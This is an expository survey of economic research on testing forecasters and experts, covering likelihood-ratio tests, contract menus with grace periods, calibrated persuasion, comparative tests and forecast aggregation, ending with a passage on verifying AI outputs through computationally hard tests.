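In Echenique and Shmaya's setting, a decision maker starts with her own theory, $\pi$, of how events will unfold. Someone offers her a different theory, $\nu$, which may be made up. Echenique and Shmaya prove that there is a test that is sure to pass a true theory and passes a false one only when adopting it in place of $\pi$ would do her no substantial harm.

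According to Olszewski and Peski, the proof uses Lebesgue's decomposition theorem to split $\nu$ into two parts by comparing it with $\pi$. One part falls on a set of infinite weather records to which $\pi$ gives probability zero. The other part has a density $f$ relative to $\pi$, which means that the probability $\nu$ gives to any set of the remaining records is the sum of $f$ over that set, weighted by $\pi$. $\nu$ passes if the actual record is in the first set or has a positive $f$. Together these records have probability 1 under $\nu$, so $\nu$ passes with probability 1 if it is true.

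The density is easier to picture as the limit of a ratio that the tester can calculate every day:

$$L_t=\frac{\nu(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{\pi(s_1,\dots,s_t)}.$$

$L_t$ is the probability that $\nu$ gave to the weather so far, divided by the probability $\pi$ gave to it. Apart from records that have probability zero under both theories, $\nu$ fails exactly when $L_t$ shrinks to zero.

Suppose $\pi$ gives rain a 50% chance each day and $\nu$ gives it 80%, with the days independent under both. A rainy day multiplies $L_t$ by 1.6 and a dry day multiplies it by 0.4. If it rains on half the days, $L_t$ is about 0.012 after 20 days and keeps shrinking, so $\nu$ fails. If it rains on 80% of days, $L_t$ grows by a factor of about 2.6 every five days, and $\nu$ passes.

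If instead $\pi$ is true and $\nu$ passes anyway, then the ratio $L_t$ has settled at some positive number. Each day's weather multiplies the ratio by the probability $\nu$ gave it divided by the probability $\pi$ gave it, so the ratio can settle only if the two theories eventually make nearly the same daily forecasts. From then on, the best action according to $\nu$ is about as good as the best action according to $\pi$.

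An ignorant expert can still pass this test, as expected from the impossibility theorems. He only has to submit $\pi$ itself, which keeps the ratio at 1, and the tester then does what she would have done anyway. The gamer in Pomatto's example, who copied the tester's benchmark and ruled out one history at random, is nearly as harmless, because his forecasts are identical to hers once the weather departs from that history. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, find more generally that when experts are strategic, a tester can test and reject opinions only in settings where the data bring Bayesian observers with different opinions to a consensus.

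### Harm by her own theory, and only in the long run

Olszewski and Peski qualify the guarantee in a footnote. The tester's expected payoffs are those that $\pi$ implies, and the comparison holds in the limit as she becomes infinitely patient.

The first qualification matters when her own theory is wrong. In the example above, suppose it really rains on 70% of days. The ratio still grows, because 70% is closer to 80% than to 50% in the relevant sense, so the false theory $\nu$ passes. Suppose also that she loses 3 by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting wet, so she should carry it only if the chance of rain is above 75%. By default she leaves it at home and loses 2.8 a day on average. If she adopts $\nu$, she carries it and loses 3 a day forever. The false theory harms her, but the test's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it holds only under her original theory $\pi$, which gives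 probability zero to a long-run frequency of 70%.

As for patience, suppose a theory gives rain a 99% chance on each of the first 100 days and agrees with $\pi$ afterward. The ratio stops changing after day 100 and never reaches zero, so the theory passes whatever the weather, but it may mislead her 100 times first. Economists describe impatience with a discount factor $\delta$, so a payoff tomorrow counts $\delta$ times as much as the same payoff today. The first 100 days then carry a share $1-\delta^{100}$ of the total weight, which is 63% if $\delta$ is 0.99 but only 1% if $\delta$ is 0.9999.

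The test also gives a result only at the end of an infinite record. A tester who needs an answer sooner could drop $\nu$ as soon as $L_t$ falls below 1/1,000. If $\nu$ is true, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 1,000. She would still bear any losses incurred before the ratio falls that low.

Echenique and Shmaya also consider a society of such testers, each with her own initial theory. Under some versions of the test, the society accepts true theories and rejects false ones. Under others, it collectively rejects most theories, including true ones, even though each tester passes a true theory with probability 1. This can happen because each tester may still fail a true theory on some set of records with probability zero, and the decomposition leaves some freedom in choosing that set. A society with a member for every possible initial theory has uncountably many members, so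 these sets can together cover nearly all possible records. This is not much of a concern for a real committee, because even with a million members, the chance that any of them fails a true theory is still zero.

### A menu of contracts

Olszewski and Peski drop the need for an initial theory. Their decision maker's default may come from her own learning rule, and she need not assign probabilities to anything. She offers the expert a menu of contracts that differ only in the length of a grace period, during which she cannot dismiss him. He picks one or rejects them all.

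While he works for her, he gives a forecast each day and she takes the action that would be best if it were correct. Write $u$ for how much better she did that day than she would have done by default, which is negative if she did worse, and $w$ for what the expert could earn elsewhere in a day. She pays him

$$w+\theta\,(u-w),$$

where $\theta$ is a small fraction, so he gets his outside wage plus a small share of the surplus. She keeps $(1-\theta)(u-w)$. With $w=0.1$, $u=0.5$ and $\theta=0.01$, he gets 0.104 and she keeps 0.396. Once the grace period is over, she dismisses him for good if the average of $u$ since the start is no higher than $w$, and she returns to her default.

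Suppose first that neither the expert nor the person who hires him discounts the future, so only long-run averages count. An uninformed expert then does her no harm. If she dismisses him at some point, her long-run average is what the default gives her. If she never does, his average surplus has stayed above zero, and she has kept most of it. This holds for any forecasts he makes and any sequence of weather, including weather she would have thought impossible.

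An informed expert is much more useful to her. His income exceeds his outside wage by $\theta/(1-\theta)$ times her gain, so the forecasts that pay him most are also the best ones for her. He has no reason to hide a pattern he has noticed by forecasting 0.5 every day, as the informed gamer described earlier could do under a calibration test. Olszewski and Peski prove that she can get as close as she likes to her first-best payoff, which is what she would get if he told her everything he knew and charged only $w$. In one version of the menu, he forecasts only on days when the forecast is worth at least $w$ to her.

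The grace period protects him from bad luck at the start. Suppose his forecasts bring a surplus of 1 on 60% of days and $-1$ on the other 40%, independently, for an average of 0.2. If she begins checking on the first day, she has an 80% chance of eventually dismissing him, even though he is useful. With a grace period of 100 days, the chance is about 4%.

This protection also gives a fraud the same 100 periods in which to do harm. If she can lose at most 1 per period, wages included, she can lose at most 100 before the first check. If the total is then zero or below, she dismisses him. If it is positive, she keeps him until it falls to zero or below, and a single bad period can take it at most 1 below. So she can lose at most 100, or 0.01 per period over a run of 10,000. A grace period of 1,000 would raise that limit to 0.1 per period.

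In an infinite run, a finite grace period doesn't affect the decision maker's average result, so she can offer grace periods of every length and let the expert choose. With only 10,000 periods, she has to set a maximum length, and she will then lose some experts whose advice takes longer than that to help.

The contract also supplies the pass mark that the Brier score lacked. Suppose the decision is which probability to announce, the loss is squared error, and the default is to announce 50%. The default then scores exactly 0.25 every day, and she dismisses the expert when his average score is no better than $0.25-w$. She doesn't need to know how predictable the weather is, because she compares him with the default rather than with the best possible forecaster. Olszewski and Peski compare this with the practice of requiring meteorologists to meet a threshold on the Brier score before other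 measures affect their pay.

They also acknowledge that, in a small departure from the tests in the impossibility theorems, an informed expert has to know enough about the future to choose the right grace period. A variant based on Hannan's method of combining sources avoids this requirement. The expert makes a recommendation every period. The decision maker treats it and her default as the two sources, and she pays him only when she follows his recommendation.

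### Why impatience breaks the guarantee

When the decision maker discounts the future, a fraud's grace period is no longer negligible. At a discount factor of 0.9999, the first 100 periods carry about 1% of the total weight, the same share as in the run of 10,000. They carry about 10% at 0.999 and most of the weight at 0.99. Olszewski and Peski prove that for any fixed discount factor below 1, under mild conditions, no menu gets her arbitrarily close to both goals.

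The conflict is clearest with a single period and no outside wage. Suppose a bad forecast can cost her 12. If the expert's share is 1%, he bears 0.12 of that and she bears the rest. To keep her own loss below 1, he must bear more than eleven-twelfths of it, but an informed expert would then keep more than eleven-twelfths of any gain. Over a long run she can give the expert a small share and limit her losses by dismissing him, but in a single period the loss occurs before she can do so.

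Whether the problem fades as she becomes more patient depends on whether the expert can stop forecasting for a while and then resume. Olszewski and Peski call a contract irreversible if he can't resume after stopping, for instance because he loses skills or equipment specific to the job. A two-day example adapted from theirs shows the difficulty. Each day she can bet on rain, bet on dry weather or do nothing. A correct bet gains 6, a wrong one loses 12, and the expert's time is worth 1 a day.

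One expert knows that the chance of rain on the first day is 50%. He also knows that if it rains that day, it will rain on the second, and that if it doesn't, the chance of rain on the second day is again 50%. Under an irreversible contract, she must hire him on the first day to have him available on the second. If the first day is dry, he has given her nothing useful, and she can pay him almost nothing, because an ignorant expert could have done the same. He then earns 1 elsewhere on the second day. He could have earned 2 by refusing the job, so to get him to accept, she has to pay him about 3 if it rains on the first day.

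But a second expert, who knows that it will rain on both days, can accept the same contract, imitate the first expert's forecasts and collect 3 for certain. So she cannot get his knowledge for less than 3, though his time is worth only 2. Olszewski and Peski show that this kind of loss persists under irreversible contracts, however patient she is. With a reversible contract, she could leave the first expert at his other job on the first day and hire him for the second only if it had rained. She would no longer pay a premium for a day when he had nothing to tell her.

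Reversible contracts restore the guarantee in the limit, as $\delta$ approaches 1. The expert chooses the days on which to forecast, and the decision maker reviews his record at regular intervals. If his average surplus in a review period is too far below zero, she dismisses him permanently, despite the name "reversible". The review period has to be short enough that one disastrous period does little harm, and long enough that an honest expert will rarely fail by bad luck. Only a very patient decision maker can satisfy both conditions. If gains and losses are at most about 1 a day and she will tolerate a loss of 0.1, the constants in the proof require review periods of roughly 240,000 days, or more than 650 years. The proof does not try to minimize this length, and a real decision maker could use shorter periods, but the theorem does not show how much shorter.

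### Contracts that rely on the expert's caution

A decision maker with only one observation can still get some protection from an ignorant expert if she can predict how that expert will respond to incentives. Sandroni (2014), in *At Least Do No Harm*, shows that she can give informed experts a reason to be honest and uninformed experts a reason to report the view she already held, even if she doesn't know how either feels about risk.

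A simple payment rule can make an ignorant expert harmless if he judges a contract by its worst case. The person hiring him pays him the amount by which his Brier score beats her own. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. If he says 70%, he gains 0.16 if it rains and pays 0.24 if it doesn't. If he knows that 70% is correct, he expects to gain 0.04 by saying so, which is more than he would expect from any other forecast. If he has no idea, he can guarantee himself zero by repeating her 50%, and any other forecast might cost him money.

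This does not contradict the one-period impossibility result, because Olszewski and Peski require safety against every forecast an expert might make, including foolish ones. Under this payment rule, an overconfident fraud who says 95% can still do harm.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) showed that when there is only one expert, an ignorant one will accept any contract that an informed one would. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, try to keep the ignorant expert out by adding a rival. The decision maker pays each expert the amount by which his Brier score beats the other's, plus a small bonus. An expert who knows the truth expects at least the bonus, whatever his rival says. An ignorant expert has to consider that his rival may know the truth. If he thinks that a 20% and an 80% chance of rain are both plausible, his safest forecast is 50%, and in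 the worst case he expects to lose 0.09 before the bonus, so he turns down any contract with a bonus smaller than that.

The method also separates experts by how precisely they know the chance. An expert who is sure of it to within 10 percentage points risks losing 0.01, and one who is sure only to within 20 points risks losing 0.04. A bonus of 0.02 therefore attracts only the first.

Barreras and Riascos present this as the conclusion to the debate over screening, which seems too strong. The decision maker has to find out what the experts consider plausible, because the bonus depends on it. The ignorant expert must be extremely averse to uncertainty and must take seriously the possibility that his rival is informed. If two ignorant experts agree to say the same thing, both collect the bonus, as Barreras and Riascos acknowledge.

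### Experts who have to find out

An informed expert in these models either already knows the process or learns it at a cost the decision maker can count on him to bear. Olszewski and Peski note that $w$ can stand for the cost of learning enough to make a forecast, which the expert in their model bears every day he forecasts. If the decision maker cannot see whether he has done the work, the small bonus may not be enough to make him do it.

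With the earlier figures, a studied forecast is worth 0.5 to her, $w$ is 0.1 and is now the cost of studying, and his bonus share is 1%. On days when he doesn't study, he tells her to do what she would have done anyway. Studying for a day costs him 0.1 and raises his pay by only 0.005. To avoid dismissal, he needs an average $u$ just above 0.1, so he has to study slightly more than one day in five. She ends up barely better off than her default, whereas honest work would have gained her nearly 0.4 a day. To make daily study worthwhile for him, she would have to raise his share to 20%.

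The false expert is still harmless, but he is far from equivalent to an honest one. Economists have separately studied how to pay people to gather information, and some have since combined that work with expert testing. They look for tests that charlatans fail in settings where competent experts must first acquire their knowledge.

### When nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out

A decision maker can dismiss an expert for doing worse than the default only if she knows how the default would have done. This is easy when the choice is whether to carry an umbrella, because she sees whether it rains either way. But a government that goes to war doesn't see what would have happened if it had stayed out.

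Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studies this problem. In each period a decision maker, such as a government, chooses an option, and an adviser, such as the opposition, recommends one. The public sees the choice and the recommendation, but only the payoff of the chosen option. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more, and the public wants to find out which. Babichenko assumes that each wants only to be judged the better informed. He focuses on scoring tests, which score each period and base the verdict on the average.

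If the decision maker and the adviser choose simultaneously, the public can find out which of them is better informed. With two options, the test adds the payoff to the decision maker's score when their choices match and subtracts it when they differ. The decision maker tries to match the adviser, who tries to avoid a match. In the long run, the better informed of the two wins.

But the decision maker now chooses to win a guessing game rather than to benefit the public. Suppose both players know that one option gives the public 9 and the other gives it 1. Taking the better option raises the stakes of both a match and a mismatch, and in equilibrium she takes it only one time in ten. The public then gets 1.8 on average instead of 9. Babichenko proves that no scoring test with two options can both identify the better informed agent and guarantee more than half of the attainable payoff. Choosing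 by coin toss already guarantees half. Tests outside this class can do better if the public accepts some chance of picking the wrong agent.

If one side moves after seeing the other's choice, as an opposition usually does, no scoring test can identify the better informed agent in general. One exception is a choice between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky project. If the adviser speaks first, the public can judge his advice whenever the decision maker goes ahead with the project. But if the decision maker moves first and rejects a good project, the adviser cannot prove that it was good.

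Babichenko notes that even if both honestly chose what they thought best, the public could not tell from the record whether following the adviser would have been better.

A decision maker who hires her own adviser has an option that Babichenko's public lacks, because she controls the choices. She can ignore the advice on a randomly chosen tenth of occasions, take her default action instead, and use the results to estimate what the default is worth. She gives up about a tenth of the benefit of good advice by doing this. The method works for many small decisions, but hardly at all for a decision such as whether to go to war.

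### What both constructions assume

Echenique and Shmaya's test and Olszewski and Peski's contracts differ in their details, but their guarantees depend on much the same conditions.

- The decision maker has a default and can return to it. If the default is bad, a promise that she will do no worse is worth little.
- She learns what happened in each period whatever she did, and can work out what the default would have earned.
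- Her actions don't affect later events. The weather may depend on past weather, but not on whether she carried an umbrella. If one day's bad advice could spoil her options on later days, dismissing the adviser would not bring her back to where she would have been.
- There is a limit to what she can lose in one period. Without it, even a grace period of one day could cost her any amount.
- She is patient, and the record is long compared with the time during which a fraud can mislead her.
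- Her payoff covers everything she cares about, and the expert can affect her only through his forecasts and his pay.
- For an informed expert to be as good as honest, he must want to report what he knows. Echenique and Shmaya's guarantee that a true theory will pass is of use only if he submits it. Olszewski and Peski give him a share of her gains, which is enough if money is all he wants from the arrangement.

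## The view that motives matter: what a calibrated forecaster with its own aims can withhold

Olszewski and Peski's contracts suit an expert who cares only about his pay, because the decision maker can tie his pay to her gains. Many advisers also care about what she does. A financial analyst who earns a commission on an asset wants his clients to buy it whether or not it is likely to do well. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, find that such an adviser can sometimes gain a lot by shading his forecasts, even if his clients trust him only while he is calibrated. An adviser who knows the true probabilities may be able to stay perfectly calibrated and still leave his client no better off than if she had ignored him.

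### The forecasting game

Each day the forecaster, or sender, announces a probability. The decision maker, or receiver, then chooses an action, and both see the outcome. The sender knows the true chance each day. The receiver knows nothing about the process or the sender's strategy, so she relies on his record. If his calibration error so far is within a set margin, she believes the day's forecast and takes the best action for her given that forecast. When two actions are equally good for her, she takes the one he prefers. If his error is too large, she ignores him that day and he incurs a penalty. The margin shrinks toward zero, but slowly enough that an honest sender will rarely exceed it through bad luck.

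Suppose the receiver is an investor who decides each day whether to buy an asset. She gains 1 if she buys and the asset succeeds, loses 1 if she buys and it fails, and gets 0 if she doesn't buy. The asset has an 80% chance of success on half the days and a 20% chance on the other half. The sender knows which days are which and earns a commission of 1 whenever she buys.

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Days she buys if she believes them | Her average gain per day |
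|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on good days, 20% on bad days | Yes | Half | 0.3 |
| 60% or 40%, with good and bad days partly mixed | Yes | Half | 0.1 |
| 50% every day | Yes | All | 0 |
| 100% on good days, 0% on bad days | No | Half | 0.3 |

Truthful forecasts earn the buyer 0.3 a day, because half the days are good and buying on a good day gains 0.6 on average. A sender who says 50% every day is also calibrated, since the asset succeeds half the time. His forecast leaves her indifferent between buying and not buying, so she buys every day and earns nothing on average. This doubles his commission, because with truthful forecasts she would buy only on good days. He leaves her no worse off than if she had never bought, but she earns 0.3 a day less than she would with an honest adviser.

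The example doesn't depend on the tie. The sender could say 51% on all the good days and most of the bad ones, and 20% on the remaining 3% of days, and still be calibrated. She would then strictly prefer to buy on 97% of days and earn about 0.02 a day.

### Which forecasts can pass

Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, the forecasts that can pass are the mean-preserving contractions of the truthful ones. A sender makes a mean-preserving contraction by pooling days with different true probabilities and forecasting the pool's average probability for all of them. This makes the forecasts less spread out but keeps their overall average the same. To produce the 60% forecasts in the table, he pools two-thirds of the good days with one-third of the bad ones, which gives a success rate of $(2\times 80\%+20\%)/3=60\%$. He can't make his forecasts more extreme than the truth, because he can't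 pick out a set of days on which success is certain. The result assumes a stationary ergodic process, which roughly means that the statistical pattern doesn't change over time and that every long record shows the same frequencies.

The effect of pooling on the receiver follows from a general property of decisions. Let $V(q)$ be the most she can expect to earn on a day when the chance of success is $q$. In the example, $V(q)$ is $2q-1$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. In any decision problem, $V$ is convex. This means that she earns at least as much on average when she can tell two sorts of day apart as when she knows only their average, because she is free to ignore the difference. Write $\lambda(p)$ for the share of days with true probability $p$, $\nu(f)$ for the share with forecast $f$, and $m$ for the overall frequency of success. If the forecasts are calibrated, then

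$$V(m)\;\le\;\sum_f \nu(f)\,V(f)\;\le\;\sum_p \lambda(p)\,V(p).$$

The middle sum is what she earns by believing the forecasts. The left side is the most she could earn by taking the same action every day, and the right side is what she would earn with an honest adviser who had the same knowledge. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.3. Calibration guarantees her at least the left-hand amount, and the sender decides how much more she gets, up to the right-hand amount.

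The lower figure is her default only if she has no useful information of her own. In Jain and Perchet's version of the 80/20 process, the chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. An investor who noticed such a pattern could earn 0.3 a day without help. Trusting "50%" would harm her, as it harmed the umbrella user who knew that the weather alternated. The receiver in the model doesn't look for such patterns. The buying example is more convincing if the sender's knowledge comes from something the investor can't see, such as a company's private accounts.

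### How the test helps the sender

The sender's problem is the one Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied in 2011 under the name Bayesian persuasion. In their model, a sender publicly commits to a rule for what he will say in each situation before he learns which situation he is in. The receiver knows the rule and uses it to work out what the message implies. The persuasion value is the highest average payoff the sender can get from any such rule.

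Suppose 30 days in 100 are good, with an 80% chance of success, and the other 70 have a 20% chance. The overall success rate is 38%, so the investor would never buy if the forecast were constant. If the sender is truthful, she buys on the 30 good days and gains 18. The sender can get her to buy more often by saying "50%" on all 30 good days and on 30 randomly chosen bad ones, and "20%" on the other 40. The asset then succeeds on 30 of the 60 days forecast at 50%, 24 of them good and 6 bad. She buys on all 60 and gains nothing. The sender cannot get her to buy more often than that, because adding more bad days to the pool would bring its success rate below 50%.

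In a single meeting, the buyer would have no reason to believe the forecaster. He wants her to buy on bad days as much as on good ones, so once he knows which kind of day it is, he will say whatever makes her buy. Economists usually have to assume that he can commit to a rule for choosing his forecasts. Jain and Perchet prove that a calibration test can replace that commitment. An informed forecaster who faces the test repeatedly can get the full persuasion value, and no strategy gets him more. He picks each day's forecast at random, using fixed probabilities that depend on that day's true chance of success. If he says "50%" on too many bad days, the success rate after that forecast falls below 50% and he fails the test.

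In the market with 30 good days in 100, the investor buys nothing if she has no reason to believe the forecaster, so she gains nothing. With the test, his sales rise from 0 to 60 days in 100, but she still gains nothing.

The theorem requires a large enough penalty for failing the test. Otherwise, the sender might profit by failing now and then, if that improved his results on the days when the client does trust him. When a purchase is worth 1 to him, the proof requires a penalty of more than about 3.4 for each day he fails. A client who can only refuse to buy cannot impose a penalty that large. This requirement matters less in the first market, where a sender who says 50% every day already sells every day and has nothing to gain by failing.

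An adviser's interests may also conflict only partly with his client's. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that wants a reputation for precise forecasts but also wants users to spend time on its site, and they spend more time there when the forecasts are vague. The true chance that the market does well is 5% or 95%, equally often. For suitable weights on the two aims, the platform does best by announcing 15% and 85%, giving the wrong one of these two forecasts on one day in nine. A user who stands to gain or lose 1 would make 0.35 a day from these forecasts and 0.45 from truthful ones. The more the platform values its reputation, the closer its forecasts come to the truth.

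### What the sender gains from knowledge

Foster and Vohra proved that an ignorant sender can also pass a calibration test. Jain and Perchet work out what he can secure for himself while passing it, which depends on what produces the outcomes.

Suppose the asset succeeds on 60% of days overall, and the outcomes follow a Markov chain, in which each day's chance depends only on the last few outcomes. The ignorant sender can guarantee himself roughly what he would get by announcing the long-run average every day, so the investor buys every day. The sender doesn't have to know the chain in advance, or even that there is one. If an opponent instead chooses the outcomes to hurt him, he can be sure of selling on only about 20% of days. The opponent can make the asset succeed slightly less than half the time over the first 80% of days and every day after that. During the first stretch, the sender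 can't keep announcing "50%" or more and stay calibrated, because he doesn't know that better days are coming.

In the market where the asset succeeds on 38% of days, an ignorant sender cannot guarantee any sales, even if the outcomes follow a Markov chain, because nobody buys on a forecast of 38%. A sender who knows which days are good can use the persuasion strategy to sell on 60 days in 100. The investor gains 18 from an honest expert, but nothing from an ignorant sender or from an expert who knows everything and wants only to sell.

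### The reply that she has no regret

Jain and Perchet also prove that a receiver who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret, and they give this as a reason to use calibration to guide decisions. This is the defense of calibration described earlier, and it holds whatever the sender's motives.

But regret compares her only with rules she could have based on the forecasts she received. If she hears "50%" every day, she can always buy or never buy, and both earn 0. Buying only on good days would have earned 0.3, but she couldn't tell which days were good, so the 0.3 doesn't count as regret. In the inequality above, having no regret means she receives the whole middle sum. The difference between the middle and right-hand sums is the value of what the sender withheld, and her regret would be zero however large that difference was.

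She can't find this loss by studying her record either. The forecast was the same on good and bad days, so calibeating can't separate them, and together they look like a series of even chances.

The reply is still a good answer to an investor who worries that listening to the sender will leave her poorer than if she had never bought. It helps her less if she is deciding how much to pay him or whether to look for another adviser.

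### A receiver who learns from results

A cautious receiver might treat each forecast as a label and ignore its numerical value. After each label, she would favor the action that had done best on earlier days with that label. Jain and Perchet study a class of such learning rules, which they call mean-based. A mean-based rule almost never picks an action whose total payoff is well below another's. Several standard low-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability toward actions with better records.

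Under fairly mild conditions, an informed sender facing such a receiver can still secure the persuasion value, and in some games he can get more. In Jain and Perchet's example, the chance of outcome 1 is 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half, and the receiver has four actions. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
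| Outcome 0 | 2, 8 | 0, 7 | 4, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Outcome 1 | 2, 0 | 4, 3 | 0, 7 | 2, 8 |

If she uses a calibration test, he can average at most 2, which he gets by telling the truth. Against a mean-based learner, he is honest for the first half of the game, saying "low" on the 20% days and "high" on the 80% days. She learns to take action 1 after "low" and action 4 after "high", which gives him 2 a day and her 6.4. Halfway through, he swaps the labels. Her record for "low" is still mostly zeros, so she keeps taking action 1 for a while. As more ones come in, she moves to action 2, which is best when the chance of outcome 1 is between 25% and 50%. The chance on those days is actually 80%, so action 2 gives him 3.2 on average. The same happens in reverse after "high". He averages about 3.1 a day in the second half and 28/11, or about 2.5, over the whole game.

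Her average drops to 3.6 in the second half and is 5 overall, compared with 6.4 if the labels had been honest throughout. Yet she has no long-run regret, because by the end each label has preceded both outcomes equally often, and the best fixed action after either label would also have earned 5. If the labels had been forecasts of 20% and 80%, a calibration test would have detected the swap, since the frequency after each moves to 50%.

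### Comparing him with a rival

Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make honesty the sender's best policy. A natural idea is to compare him with another forecaster. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose a test called cross-calibration. The forecasters forecast simultaneously, and the tester groups the days by the combination of forecasts she hears. To pass, a forecaster must be calibrated within every combination that keeps recurring. If one economist repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise while another gives 30%, the frequency of rises on those days cannot match both forecasts.

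The investor can use this test against the sender who always says 50% if she also consults an honest expert. On days when the sender says 50% and the honest expert says 80%, the asset succeeds 80% of the time, so the sender fails the test. But she then no longer needs him, because she can earn 0.3 a day by following the honest expert alone.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability one, whatever the other forecasters do. When such a forecaster is present, an ignorant one can pass only if his forecasts end up close to the truth. Whatever strategy he uses, he is certain to fail unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in a topological sense. He fails in finite time, but there may be no single time limit that covers every case.

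Al-Najjar and Weinstein do get a fixed time limit in *Comparative testing of experts* (2008), using a test based on reputation. The tester multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened, and favors the forecaster with the larger product. Echenique and Shmaya's tester tracks the ratio of these two products. In the buying example, the honest expert's lead over the constant forecaster grows about sevenfold in a typical ten days and reaches about 47 to 1 after 20 days.

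A lone forecaster can pass the test by announcing a mixture of the possible processes, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that this trick fails against a rival who knows which process is real. For example, the 50% forecast is correct for somebody who can't tell good days from bad ones, but it loses to a forecaster who can.

### When no rival is both informed and honest

These results require at least one forecaster who knows the truth and reports it. Without one, an ignorant forecaster who knows his rivals' strategies can pass the cross-calibration test, because their forecasts and the test together form a single test that he understands. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test picks the better of two forecasters even if both are frauds, but Feinberg and Stewart note that the two can manipulate it jointly.

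*Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) considers forecasters who may all be ignorant. As Foster and Vohra describe the result, if a test selects any forecaster who knows the truth, then forecasters who don't know it can each produce false forecasts that pass, without coordinating and however the data turn out.

Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version of cross-calibration gives some protection here. If the forecasters randomize independently, no two ignorant ones can both pass, except on a small set of outcome sequences. This does not contradict the other result, because an expert who knows the truth sometimes fails the stricter test. One ignorant forecaster may still pass, and forecasters who can coordinate their randomization can act as a single forecaster and pass together.

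The word "small" can also mislead, because a set that is small in Feinberg and Stewart's technical sense can still have probability one. They show that the outcome sequences on which any fixed theory is calibrated form a small set, although such a sequence is certain to occur if the theory is true. Suppose two brokers earn commissions, know which days are good, and say 50% every day. Their forecasts never differ, so cross-calibration reduces to ordinary calibration and both pass. The products of their probabilities are also equal. The sequences on which they pass form a small set, but in this market a sequence from that set occurs with probability one.

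The brokers don't have to conspire to do this, since each may find that 50% sells best. One of them might give a different number if he wanted her business for himself and not just more sales of the asset. Feinberg and Stewart raise the possibility of paying experts to work against collusion, but they say this would require a model of the experts' incentives, which their paper doesn't have.

### Combining forecasts that each withhold something

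If two forecasters withhold different information, the receiver may be able to recover some of it. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated experts and three equal blocks of days.

| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's forecast | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Expert 2's forecast | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Actual frequency | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

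The receiver can work out the bottom row from the other two. Expert 2 is calibrated, so the frequency in the first block is 2/3. Expert 1 is calibrated, so the average over the first two blocks is 1/3, and the frequency in the second block must be 0. With the investor's payoffs, the receiver earns 1/9 a day if she follows either expert alone, because she buys in only one block. If she uses both, she buys in two blocks and earns 2/9.

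Calibration usually leaves several possibilities for what a combination of forecasts means. Guo and colleagues look for the rule with the best worst case over all the frequencies that calibration allows, which a computer can find by linear programming. If the experts are exactly calibrated, this rule guarantees at least as much as the best single expert, but sometimes no more. In another of their examples, someone who knew how the experts got their information could average 5/3, or about 1.67, a day. The cautious rule guarantees 23/14, or about 1.64, the same as listening to the better expert alone.

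She can learn the cautious rule without seeing any outcomes, as long as the combinations of forecasts come from a fixed distribution. If they can arrive in any order, no method works in every case. Guo and colleagues describe two sequences that look identical for the first third of the days but call for opposite actions during that time, so any method will do badly on at least one of them.

If she does see the outcomes, she can learn the best action for each combination of forecasts directly and do about as well as the best such rule in hindsight, but she needs a long record. Two experts who each use ten different forecasts give 100 combinations. If she has two actions with payoffs between $-1$ and 1, Guo and colleagues' bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about 55,000 days, or 150 years. Each additional expert who uses ten forecasts multiplies that time by ten.

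Guo and colleagues take the experts' forecasts as given and do not ask how experts would respond to having their forecasts combined. The investor whose two brokers both say 50% every day always hears the same pair of forecasts, so she gains nothing by combining them.

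## The view that AI outputs can be judged without trusting the AI

A person who wants the prime factors of a large number can check an answer by multiplying the factors together. If the product is right, she has what she wanted, whoever supplied the factors and for whatever reason. The investor with two brokers was worse placed, because she could only look at a record that hid what they knew. Some people who write about AI think that much of the work developers want from AI models is more like factoring than like investment advice. If so, a model's motives matter less than they seem to, and so does its alignment, meaning whether it really has the aims its developers intend.

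### A test that takes real ability to game

Under Sandroni's theorem, an ignorant forecaster can pass any finite test that reliably passes someone who knows the true probabilities, but the theorem doesn't limit how much computing this may take. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that runs quickly but that nobody can game without solving very hard computational problems.

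Fortnow and Vohra (2006) set out the simplest version in an earlier report with the same title. The tester treats the record of rainy and dry days as binary code. She reads the first part as a number and the rest as a list of that number's prime factors. If the list is wrong, the forecaster passes automatically. If it is right, he passes if his forecasts gave the list a probability of at least, say, 5% once the number was known.

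Suppose the record gives a number, such as 8,633, followed by its prime factors, 97 and 89. Each number has only one correct list of factors, and a forecaster fails only if that list appears after he gave it less than a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will therefore fail less than 5% of the time. An ignorant forecaster has to be able to pass on every possible record, including those that end in the right factors, so his forecasts must give any number's true factors at least a 5% chance. Anyone could then use his method to factor a number by drawing lists at random with the probabilities he gives and multiplying each one out to check it. A hundred draws would include the right list more than 99% of the time.

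Fortnow and Vohra think a fast method of factoring is unlikely to exist, because much commercial cryptography depends on there being none. They also describe a harder test based on interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a prover with unlimited power. To game that test, a forecaster would have to play the prover, and so be able to solve problems at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with moderate memory and unlimited time. In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass later used ideas from the same field to study when a test can pass informed forecasters and fail uninformed ones.

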